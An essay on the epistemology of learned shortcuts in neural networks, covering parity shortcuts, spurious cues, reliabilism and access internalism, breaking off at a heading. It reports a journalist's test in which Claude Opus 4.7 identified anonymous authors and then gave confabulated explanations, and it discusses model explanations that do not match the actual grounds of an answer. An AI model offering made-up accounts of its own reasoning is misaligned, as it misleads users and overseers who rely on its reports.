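# Learned shortcuts that a neural network cannot explain, and their standing as knowledge

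## Learned shortcuts and the grounds a network cannot report

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. During training, networks often acquire *learned shortcuts*, methods that reach an answer without the steps of a textbook procedure. Some of these shortcuts work as well as the textbook procedure, and some fail outside the training data. A network that can hold a conversation often can't describe either kind when a user asks. This raises the question of whether such a system is worse off than one that reasons explicitly in terms of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justification.

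In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and asking who wrote it. The model returned her name. It did so again for a school progress report, a film review, a 15-year-old college application essay and, given about 500 words, a fantasy novel. But she writes that its explanations were "often absolute nonsense". One explanation for the film review was that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts. She thinks the model picks up tics of prose that no human reader notices, and that the explanations are made up afterwards.

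This was one writer's informal test. At least one of her prompts urged the model to reason before answering, and the model failed on friends of hers who publish little. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that the journalist Tom Chivers replicated the result with a passage from his 2019 book, though the book may well have been in the training data. A reader of Piper's article suggested that the request to guess an author might itself point to Piper, because she is known for playing this guessing game with AI models. Chivers's result is some evidence against that explanation, but the concern is reasonable. Correct names alone are not enough to tell whether the model recognises a style or exploits a coincidence.

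### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are the network's *activations*. They differ from input to input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. During training, an automatic procedure compares the network's outputs with the correct answers on many examples and adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody chooses the method the network learns. The procedure scores only the outputs, so training can produce any method that gives the right outputs on the examples.

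A *forward pass* is one run of an input through all the layers. In a language model, a forward pass over some text yields a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. A *direct answer* is one that the model gives without first writing out any steps, so any intermediate computation has to happen in the activations. In a *chain of thought*, the model first writes out intermediate steps, and every token it writes becomes input for later passes. If someone asks for an explanation after a direct answer, the model produces it with further forward passes. Ordinary training on text does nothing to ensure that this explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

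### The light switch

In one example task, a network is given a string of 0s and 1s that records the presses of a light switch, where 1 means a press and 0 means no press. The light is off at the start, and the network must output whether it is on at the end. For 1011, the light goes on, stays on, goes off and goes on again, so the answer is "on".

That was the step-by-step method. Write $x_t$ for the symbol at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the state of the light after it, with 1 for on, 0 for off and $q_0 = 0$. Then

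$$q_t = (q_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 2,$$

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. Each state depends on the one before, so a string of $T$ symbols takes $T$ steps. A chain of thought can carry out the method literally, by writing down the state after every symbol. This also seems to help with learning: *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a more favourable guarantee for learning this task with the intermediate steps than from inputs and final answers alone.

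But the order of the presses doesn't matter. Only their parity does, that is, whether their number is odd or even:

$$q_T = (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_T) \bmod 2.$$

This is an *exact shortcut*, a compact computation that reaches the right answer by a different route on every input of the intended kind. The additions need not be done in sequence. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do the whole computation in a single layer. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, computes the running totals in parallel, and a small sub-network then takes the remainder. They count a network that simulates a process of $T$ steps as a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than $T$. They prove that for any process with finitely many states,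 a transformer whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of $T$ suffices.

Such solutions also turn up in practice. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 processes of this general sort, with strings of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each finite-state process. Memory can't account for that, since training covered at most a million strings and even a two-symbol alphabet allows $2^{100}$. These networks are about as clean a case as one could want of a system that is nearly always right and cannot report how, because they have no outputs except the states. (Language models that add numbers are a messier relative.)

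A *partial heuristic* is a rule that is truly connected with the answer but covers only some inputs or only narrows down the answer. For example, a network that predicts whether a switch is on or off might have a table in its weights that gives "off" for no presses, "on" for one, "off" for two, and "on" for three. The table is correct for the right reason within that range, but the network guesses when there are more than three presses.

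*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes the other kind of rule, which only narrows down the answer. Models had to track three objects through a series of rearrangements, which can leave them in any of six orders. Some models first computed parity, meaning whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Parity is enough to determine the state of the light switch, but here it rules out only three of the six orders, so the model needs something else to find the right one. With training on the first 25 moves, all the models looked perfect. At 50 moves, the ones that relied on the parity heuristic broke down, while those with a different algorithm could still track the objects.

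Finally, suppose that whoever compiled the training file left a blank space after every "on" string. A network that checks for the blank would get every training example right, and every test example too if the test strings came from the same file. The blank is a *spurious cue* because it goes with the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. On a file without these blanks, the network could only guess.

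*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a shortcut formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part carries, and in deployment it carries none. The blank space would not count as a shortcut under this definition, because the presses determine the answer completely and nothing can add to them, even in training. The looser definition is more useful for tasks like this one, where the network ignored information that was sufficient.

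### Which of these deserve the name

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues made the first influential use of "shortcut learning" for neural networks in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), grouping several older topics under the term, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star is in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. The network learns to classify the shapes by their location, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to chance when the shapes are moved.

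At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). Testing the network on similar pictures cannot show which rule it learned, and the network could not have inferred from the data which one its makers intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They also tell a story about rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were actually smelling the paint.

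By this definition, a spurious cue is a shortcut and a partial heuristic usually is too, but counting presses is not. Liu and colleagues note that their usage conflicts with this definition, and call their own shortcuts perfectly valid ways to represent the computation. Other definitions are closer to the older usage. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) complain that the field still has no unified formal definition. They list three lines of work, which identify shortcuts by failure on shifted data, by a non-causal link with the answer, or by fragility under tiny adversarial changes to the input. They define a shortcut as something easy to learn and misleading, and prove that a feature that always tracks the answer can never be one. Most of the literature therefore treats shortcuts as faulty by definition. Asking whether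 a shortcut can count as knowledge requires a neutral definition, since one that assumes a fault would prejudge the answer.

These kinds overlap in real networks. In the constructions of Liu and colleagues, the final sub-network has to memorise which totals are odd and which are even. Random strings of 100 symbols almost never have a total of 90, so training doesn't teach the network whether 90 is odd or even. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, probably because the networks counted correctly but reached totals they hadn't memorised as odd or even. Such a network has the design of an exact shortcut but, like a partial heuristic, works only on some inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) found that transformers coped with longer strings on counting and majority tasks but still failed on parity.

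### Grounds and reasons offered

The *grounds* of an output are the features and computations that caused it. The reasons offered are whatever the system or anyone else puts forward to support it. For example, a language model might output "on" because of the blank space and then, when a user asks why, produce the sentence "I counted the presses and got an odd number". That may be an excellent reason, and true of the string, but it played no part in causing the output.

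Epistemologists have long made this distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it, as opposed to a good reason that the person merely has. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer tested the idea with the case of a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then discovers a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he recognizes that it does, but the crimes are so horrible that only the cards can convince him. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief rests on the cards alone, the lawyer neither knows nor has a justified belief. Someone who sides with Goldman should not credit a model with knowledge for giving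 a correct explanation until there is evidence that the explanation describes the actual grounds for its output.

Humans are a poor standard for self-explanation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people were often unaware of what had influenced their judgments but answered questions about it anyway. They argued that people based these answers on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response, and that even the accurate answers were accurate only because the theory happened to fit. Piper's description of Claude is very similar. But Nisbett and Wilson also repeat an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which people who are asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name say that it just came to them, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that they don't know the name.

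*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing requirement to language models and finds that their outputs systematically fail it, because models act correctly while giving faulty explanations, and diagnose problems correctly but fail to repair them. That conclusion seems hasty, since a faulty explanation shows only that the answer doesn't rest on that explanation. The answer could still rest on a correct count of the presses, and some of the causal theories of basing that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys allow a belief to be based on a reason no one is aware of. Whether such a reason can also justify the belief is a separate dispute.

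### Worse off in what way

"Worse off" covers several complaints. One is that the output lacks justification, meaning adequate support. Another is that it isn't knowledge, which also requires truth and the absence of a certain kind of luck. On a clean file, the network that looks for blanks will be right about half the time, but nobody would call those correct answers knowledge. Understanding requires still more, such as a grasp of why only odd and even matter. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* requires that correct actions result from correct explanations, so a network that counted perfectly but gave no explanation would not qualify as understanding, whatever its standing in other respects. A further complaint is that the output is hard to correct. If a written list of states ends in the wrong answer, a checker can go down the list to the first bad entry, but a bare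 "off" gives the checker nowhere to start. Ease of correction is the most obvious advantage of explicit reasoning, provided that the written steps really produced the answer.

All of this assumes that a network has something like beliefs to assess, which philosophers dispute. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easiest argument in favour: models seem to know things, and knowledge is a kind of belief. That argument can't be used here, because whether models have knowledge is the question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the worry that internal representations may not guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next, as beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for a belief-like state, namely accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The dispute doesn't have to be settled first, because the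 question is conditional: if a network's answers are enough like beliefs to be justified or known at all, does it count against them that they come from a shortcut the network can't report?

The person who relies on the network needs no such conditional, and the same complaints can apply differently to that person. An engineer who has traced the count through the layers understands the answer in a way the network may not. A customer who sees only "on" has at best the network's track record. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts two sources where such users might find justification. One is the algorithm's inner workings, or an interpretable stand-in that imitates the algorithm near a given input. The other is the algorithm's reliability.

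Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, goes further and attributes epistemic competence mainly to the human practice that trains, checks and corrects a network, with the network as its instrument. He also warns against treating opacity as a sign of tacit knowledge, which a skilled person has but can't put into words. Much of this is persuasive, but a practice is only as reliable as its checks. If the only test file contains the blanks that give away the answer, the network that counts and the network that looks for blanks will both pass, and their users will have the same evidence for trusting them.

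## The view that reliability is enough

Neither the network that counts presses nor the network that looks for blanks can give reasons for its answers. *Reliabilists* think the first can still be better justified than the second. On their view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, so being unable to report a shortcut that works doesn't make a network's answers less justified.

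### Process reliabilism

Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the view its classic form. He starts by dropping the assumption that anyone with a justified belief can say what justifies it. He then observes that confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, and the beliefs they produce seem unjustified. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly lead to truth, and the beliefs they produce seem justified. Goldman proposes that the difference in reliability accounts for the difference in justification.

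By a process he means a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs, since only something repeatable can be right 80% of the time. Write $m$ for the process and $E$ for the environment, meaning the range of inputs and conditions in which it operates. Its reliability is then

$$R(m, E) = P(\text{the output is true} \mid m \text{ produces it in } E).$$

For Goldman, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs. He sets no exact threshold, because he thinks the ordinary notion of justification is vague about how high the proportion must be. The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

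The formula has to include the environment because the same process can do well in one environment and badly in another. The network that looks for blanks has a reliability of 1 on the file with the blanks and about 0.5 on a clean file. Goldman discusses a similar case, in which a benevolent demon arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually comes true. He isn't sure whether wishful beliefs would be justified there. He considers counting only environments that nobody has purposely arranged to suit the beliefs, but this wouldn't help with blanks that got into a file by accident. It seems simpler to say that the network is reliable on that file and unreliable elsewhere, and that its users care about its performance elsewhere.

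The formula doesn't mention an ability to report. Goldman's main example of a justified belief without an available justification is one whose evidence the believer has forgotten. If the original evidence was good and the memory is sound, the belief is still justified, though the person may be unable to give reasons for it. He also mentions savants who can't report their computations, to make the point that a mental operation can take place without being open to introspection.

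Explicit reasoning gets no special privilege on this account. Goldman calls a reasoning process *conditionally reliable* if its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true, and reasoning confers justification only if it meets that standard. A chain of thought is then one more process with a success rate, which may be lower than that of a direct answer. Suppose a written derivation has 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time independently of the others, and the conclusion needs all of them. The chance that every step is right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A compact computation that is right 98% of the time would be the better source, even though nobody could check it line by line. (Goldman admits in a note that his own principles would count the conclusion of such a chain as justified. He replies that they describe an ordinary notion that people formed without thinking of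 this problem.)

Goldman adds the condition that a belief from a reliable process is unjustified if the believer has evidence against it that he could and should have used. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him a false story about amnesia and pseudo-memories. Jones goes on believing the memories, and Goldman thinks these beliefs are unjustified. A language model would be in a similar position if its prompt contained trustworthy evidence that it gets long sums wrong and it answered as confidently as before. A small network whose only inputs are 0s and 1s has no such evidence to ignore. Goldman does not require a belief in one's own reliability, since that would deny justified beliefs to animals and young children. So on his view a network that cannot describe its reliable method can still have justified beliefs,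 unless it ignores evidence that the method is unreliable.

### The chicken-sexer

The standard example of knowledge without reasons is the chicken-sexer. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, when the two look almost identical. In the philosophers' story, an expert picks up a chick, says "male" or "female", and is nearly always right but has no idea how. In some versions, the experts think they go by sight but really go by smell. Many people feel that the expert knows the chick's sex, which suggests that a knower needn't be able to report the method. Thought experiments about unwitting clairvoyants and Robert Brandom's criticism of reliabilism both challenge that inference.

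Real chicken-sexers know at least where the evidence is, because they open the chick's vent and look for a small structure inside. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar used the knowledge of a very experienced sexer to write short instructions for beginners on where to look in a photograph of the region and which shapes indicated a male or a female. People with no experience did only slightly better than chance before reading the instructions, and about as well as experienced sexers on the same photographs afterwards. Much of the supposedly inexpressible skill could evidently be put into words, though reading a page of text doesn't make anyone a professional, who has to handle live chicks at speed.

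This removes a popular piece of real-life evidence, but the argument still works because a philosopher can stipulate an expert who has no idea how they do it. Neural networks such as the light-switch transformers are better examples. Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment also shows that a report lets other people acquire the skill quickly. A network that can't describe its shortcut lacks that advantage, even if its own answers are just as well supported.

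Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, use a more modest example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert matches what he sees to a large store of memories by a process he couldn't fully describe. Only the expert's belief is justified. Smart and colleagues compare him to a network trained on millions of pictures of birds, which may be even more reliable on pictures like those it was trained on. The comparison is imperfect, since the expert could presumably give the pink spots as a reason for his identification.

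In *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (2011), Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman trained two networks to label photographs of faces as male or female, each on about half of a set of 89. Both networks were right on roughly 89% of the faces they hadn't seen, but they arranged the faces differently in their internal activations. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed defining reliability by how well such an arrangement preserves the similarities between things in the world. Guarini and colleagues object that people can tell a network is reliable from its performance, before they know anything about its internal structure. With only 44 or 45 test faces, each figure could easily be off by several points, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. It distinguishes what reliability is from what explains it, and a defender of unreportable shortcuts needs that distinction.

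### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for justification. Most large computations are opaque to everybody, because no human could go through all the steps in a lifetime. If justified belief in a result required checking every step, scientists would not be justified in believing their simulations. A scientist who uses an opaque program still needs some reason to think it is reliable.

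Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject that requirement. Their *computational reliabilism* holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, and it looks for evidence of reliability outside the individual computation. They list four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
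- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other treated local populations as uniform. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5–10% more of the population infected.
- *A history of successes and failures* with the techniques that went into the program.
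- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider rather weak on its own.

For Goldman, a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone has shown that it is reliable. But Durán and Formanek ask researchers to give reasons for trusting the checks themselves, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. So on their account, the scientist needs access to some evidence about the network, even though the network needs no access to its own grounds.

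Not all of this evidence applies to a trained network. Verification compares a program with a mathematical model that somebody wrote beforehand, and most learned tasks have no such model. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same examples. Five networks trained on the file with the blanks might agree perfectly because all five rely on the blanks.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*: technical performance, such as accuracy and tolerance of changed conditions; the scientific concepts and theories built into the system; and how scientists and the public debate, test and accept it. His example of a failure is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using over 1,850 identity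 photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán treats as about 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network couldn't fit just any labels. Durán still calls it unreliable, because it used no theory of crime.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with the view that being reliable is only a matter of being right. If the network really would be right 95% of the time on the people it will be used on, a follower of Goldman should call it reliable, however objectionable its use. More plausibly, the test figure is a poor guide to that rate. The random labels don't rule out a systematic difference between the two sets of photographs that has nothing to do with crime. If so, the missing theory is a reason to suspect that the cue may not last, which fits reliabilism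 well. If Durán means that a process can't be reliable without the right concepts, he has moved towards a different view of justification.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why a test score alone is weak evidence. Networks can do equally well on a test and still behave differently in use, like the rival rules for telling stars from moons. Some domains also contain so many kinds of unusual case that even a large test set will miss many of them. Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in trusting these systems, but that past success isn't enough and opacity makes it harder to see which networks will generalise. His argument concerns the evidence for reliability, so it doesn't affect Goldman's definition, but it does matter for computational reliabilism. Inspecting a network may be one of the better ways to find out when it will fail, even if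 inspection is unnecessary in principle.

### Which process, and how reliable?

The formula for reliability needs a process and an environment, and each can be described in many ways. Goldman himself noticed this difficulty, which is called the *generality problem*. If a description is so narrow that it covers only one belief, the process is completely reliable if that belief is true and completely unreliable if it is false. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the description that counts.

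An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a network adds whole numbers and is right on 99.9% of sums without a long chain of carries, but on only 5% of sums with one. In 4,444,445 + 5,555,555, every column passes a 1 to the next, so this sum has a long chain. If 2% of the sums it meets are like this, its overall reliability is

$$0.98 \times 0.999 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.98.$$

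The network outputs 10,000,000 for this sum, which is correct. The process that produced the answer is right 98% of the time on addition in general, but 5% of the time on addition with a long chain of carries. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, the process is right 100% of the time on these two numbers. The first and third figures would make the belief justified, but the second wouldn't.

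The middle figure seems to be the relevant one, because anyone who knew the facts and saw the digits would be foolish to rely on the 98%. But Goldman tentatively suggests that the relevant processes are *content-neutral*, meaning that they accept inputs with any content. He intends this rule to exclude processes like believing whatever the Pope asserts, but it also seems to exclude a process restricted to sums with long carries.

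James Beebe made a more promising proposal in 2004. He suggested that two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same kind of system solved the same kind of problem by the same algorithm. Within that type, one should take the broadest class of cases in which no further factor affects the chance of a true output. This correctly divides the sums by their carries. But in a network with fixed outputs, the particular digits are always a further factor, so one could keep dividing until the network was either always right or always wrong within each class.

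A sensible way to group the sums is by whether the network's mechanism works on them. Perhaps the network adds each column separately and uses only the three columns to its right to work out the carry. That would explain why it fails on long chains of carries, and would be a reason to group those sums together without splitting them further. It would also suggest that the few correct answers on long chains are luck. This doesn't completely solve the problem, because a mechanism can also be described at several levels of detail, but it is much less arbitrary than choosing whichever class gives the desired verdict. A reliabilist can accept it without conceding that the network needs to report anything, since the mechanism is the same whether or not anyone has examined it. Finding the relevant reliability figure may still require examining the mechanism or testing the network on sums sorted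 by chain length.

The environment raises the same problem. If 40% of an accountant's sums contain long chains, the overall figure drops from 98% to about 62%, with no change inside the network. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that reliabilists therefore need a method for fixing the range of situations over which they measure reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global* reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from *local* reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. Goldman's later account of knowledge, from 1986, combines the two. The adder shows why one might want both, since its excellent global reliability gives little assurance about this particular sum.

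### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys raised a different objection, which Durán reports and tries to answer. Suppose a facial recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then makes one egregious mistake. The mistake hardly changes the frequency of correct outputs, so a reliabilist who counts only frequencies should keep trusting the program. Humphreys thinks the error can be reason enough to withdraw that trust, because serious errors can "undermine the belief that the agent truly knows what they are talking about".

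Durán's most vivid example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software stored horizontal velocity as a 64-bit number, which was too big to convert to 16 bits. The engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked every time, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

His reply is that such errors usually show that some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that each fault calls for a different response:

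- If conditions have changed, as when travellers began wearing surgical masks in front of face scanners, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the program.
- If the indicator was wrong from the start, as with the face classifier for criminals, they should replace it with a better one and judge the program by that.
- If nobody thought of the relevant check, the people who use the system have to catch the error themselves. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Her doctors could have found this out by going through her history.

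Durán also allows for bad luck. If a serious error doesn't recur when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, users may treat it as a random fault and keep their trust. This helps little with learned shortcuts. A deterministic network will repeat its mistake whenever it gets the same input, so by this test nearly all its errors are systematic. Durán concedes that his conditions probably won't cover every case, but he doubts that any theory of justification could rule out serious errors.

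Humphreys' objection seems to combine two points, one of which is about the cost of errors. If a program errs once in 10,000 uses and each error costs £1 million, it loses £100 per use on average. If another errs once in 100 uses and each error costs £10, it loses 10p. It may be wise to use only the second, even though the first errs far less often. The cost of errors is a reason to be careful about acting on an output, but it doesn't show that the output is less likely to be true.

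Humphreys's other point, about evidence, is stronger. A bizarre mistake can reveal that a system doesn't work the way its users assumed. With the invented adder, sums with long chains make up 2% of the total but produce about 95% of the errors. A single wrong answer barely changes the overall accuracy of 98%, but an engineer who investigates it will probably find a whole class of sums on which the adder is nearly always wrong. The engineer should then stop trusting the adder on that class and keep trusting it on the rest. Durán's suspension of trust under changed conditions is much the same. This response works only if somebody can tell where the bad class begins, which is a practical form of the generality problem.

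### When being right is not enough

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in an opaque model's output, and conclude that calls for explanation may be misplaced when the only question is whether to believe it. They object to relying on reliability alone for decisions about people. One of their examples is COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Its score can affect whether he goes free. They argue that such a decision also needs moral justification, which requires at least that the person can contest it, for instance by pointing to circumstances the program left out, and that someone is answerable for it. A score alone gives the prisoner no reasoning to dispute, and a high success rate across 10,000 prisoners doesn't explain why this one should stay in prison.

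A reliabilist can agree with all of this. It shows that a justified belief may not be enough to justify an action, which would also be true if the belief came from a human expert with a good record and no explanation. Smart and colleagues want a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, through which people can challenge its outputs and hold its makers and users to account, but they don't ask for the model itself to become explicable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that users may not simply assume the results are correct, because an error can have serious moral and legal consequences.

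Still, a human procedure can't easily make up for missing reasons, because the prisoner needs to know what counted against him in order to dispute it. A written explanation from the model would help only if it gave the actual grounds for the score. If the score depended on his postcode but the explanation cited his previous offences, he could spend his whole appeal disputing something that had made no difference.

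## The view that a knower needs access to its reasons

*Access internalists* hold that a belief is justified only if the believer can become aware, by reflection, of what supports it. A network that counts switch presses perfectly but has no access to the count or to its own success rate does not meet this condition.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour held a strict version of the view. He defined an internalist theory as one that requires all the factors that justify a person's belief to be accessible to that person (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). Externalists such as Goldman require only that there be a reason why the belief is likely to be true, even if the believer has no grasp of it. BonJour objects that this wouldn't be the believer's own reason, writing that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion" (quoted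 in Information Philosopher, *Laurence BonJour*).

Having access to a reason is different from being able to report it. Someone who loses the power of speech still has access to her reasons, and a language model might print a reason without having access to anything. But a model's reports are the most obvious evidence of what it can access, so in practice access and reporting are hard to separate. Some internalists don't require access. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, prefer *mentalism*, the view that justification depends on the believer's mental states, whether or not the believer can access them. If a network's activations were mental states, a mentalist could count them as support even if the network could never report them.

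### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) describes four clairvoyants whose powers are completely reliable in the conditions at hand. Each comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Samantha believes this despite news reports and television pictures that place him in Washington, which are part of an official hoax. Casper trusts his power although every earlier attempt to check it seemed to fail. Maud ignores extensive scientific evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. These three seem unjustified, and Goldman can agree, because they ignore contrary evidence as Jones did when he kept trusting his childhood memories.

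Norman is the difficult case for Goldman, because he has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general, his own clairvoyance, or the President's being in New York. BonJour argues that if Norman believes he is clairvoyant, nothing supports that belief, so it can't support his belief about the President. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to treat his thought about the President as more than a hunch. Either way, BonJour thinks it is irrational for Norman to keep the belief about the President, and that from Norman's own standpoint it would be an accident if it were true.

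Some invented numbers make this more precise. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unexplained hunches of this kind comes from a perfect power and the rest are right 2% of the time. Someone who knows only these figures, and that he has had a hunch, should put its chance of being right at

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.02 \approx 0.021.$$

An onlooker who had watched Norman get hundreds of such beliefs right would put the probability that this one is true close to 1. Norman and the onlooker are judging the same belief, produced by the same process, but the onlooker has more information. BonJour thinks Norman's justification depends on the information Norman has.

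BonJour supports this with a hypothetical bet. Norman also believes that the Attorney General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that is fairly good but not good enough for knowledge. If Norman had to stake his life on one of the two beliefs, it would be more reasonable to choose the one about the Attorney General, even though the other comes from a perfectly reliable process. This is probably BonJour's best argument, because it doesn't depend on blaming Norman for anything.

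BonJour's talk of blame is a weak point. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Responsibility fits badly with a small network that can neither withhold an output nor look for evidence. Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman ought to reason that if he had such a power, he would have noticed some sign of it by now. That would make the belief unjustified on reliabilist grounds too, but only by giving Norman the evidence that BonJour stipulated he lacks. Morgan (2009) suggests a compromise in *Spectrum Epistemology*, calling a belief like Norman's epistemically rational but not justified.

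### Truetemp

Keith Lehrer, who invented the example of the superstitious lawyer, gave another well-known case in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon puts a tiny device in the head of a Mr Truetemp, who has no idea that it is there. An accurate thermometer in the device takes the temperature at his scalp, and a computer connected to it makes him think, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts these thoughts without reflection and never checks them against a thermometer.

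Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, since he has no idea that the information is correct. This fits Lehrer's general view that justification depends on what a person accepts: "Acceptance is the fuel for the engine of justification" (quoted in UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*). Truetemp accepts nothing about where his thoughts come from or how often they are right.

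The lack of access matters most when sources conflict. If a faulty wall thermometer contradicts Truetemp's belief about the temperature, he can't tell which to trust, even though his own instrument is better. A language model could be in the same position if it gave the direct answer "on" and the user insisted that the light was off. If it had access to the count, it could check it, and if it had access to its success rate on such strings, it could work out how firmly to stand by the answer. Without either, it has no good basis for standing firm or giving way. Even a reliabilist therefore has reason to care about access, because a system that can't weigh its answers against objections may become less reliable over a conversation.

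Lehrer's claim that Truetemp lacks knowledge is less obvious than he supposed. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, gave students a version in which a falling rock rewires the brain of a man named Charles. The students read this and other cases in varying orders, and rated their agreement that Charles knows the temperature from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After the researchers excluded 8 of the 228 students, the average rating was 2.8 when the Truetemp case came first, 2.4 when it came just after a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemist recalls a journal article, and 3.2 when it came just after a clear case of ignorance, in which a man has a "special feeling" about a coin. Swain and colleagues concluded that such unstable reactions are poor evidence against reliabilism.

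This effect has not held up well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reported failed replications. In a later online experiment with 1,626 participants, the averages were 3.61 for the Truetemp case alone, 3.47 after the chemist and 3.53 after the coin. One experiment with yes-or-no answers did find a shift, with 39% saying that Charles knows when they read the case alone and 57% saying so after the coin. But another, with wording very close to Lehrer's, found no significant effect of order, and 61% of the people who read the case alone said that Charles knows. That majority is a bigger problem for Lehrer than the order effect was. These results don't affect BonJour's argument about the bet, since nobody asked the participants what it would be reasonable for Charles to do.

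### A suitable history

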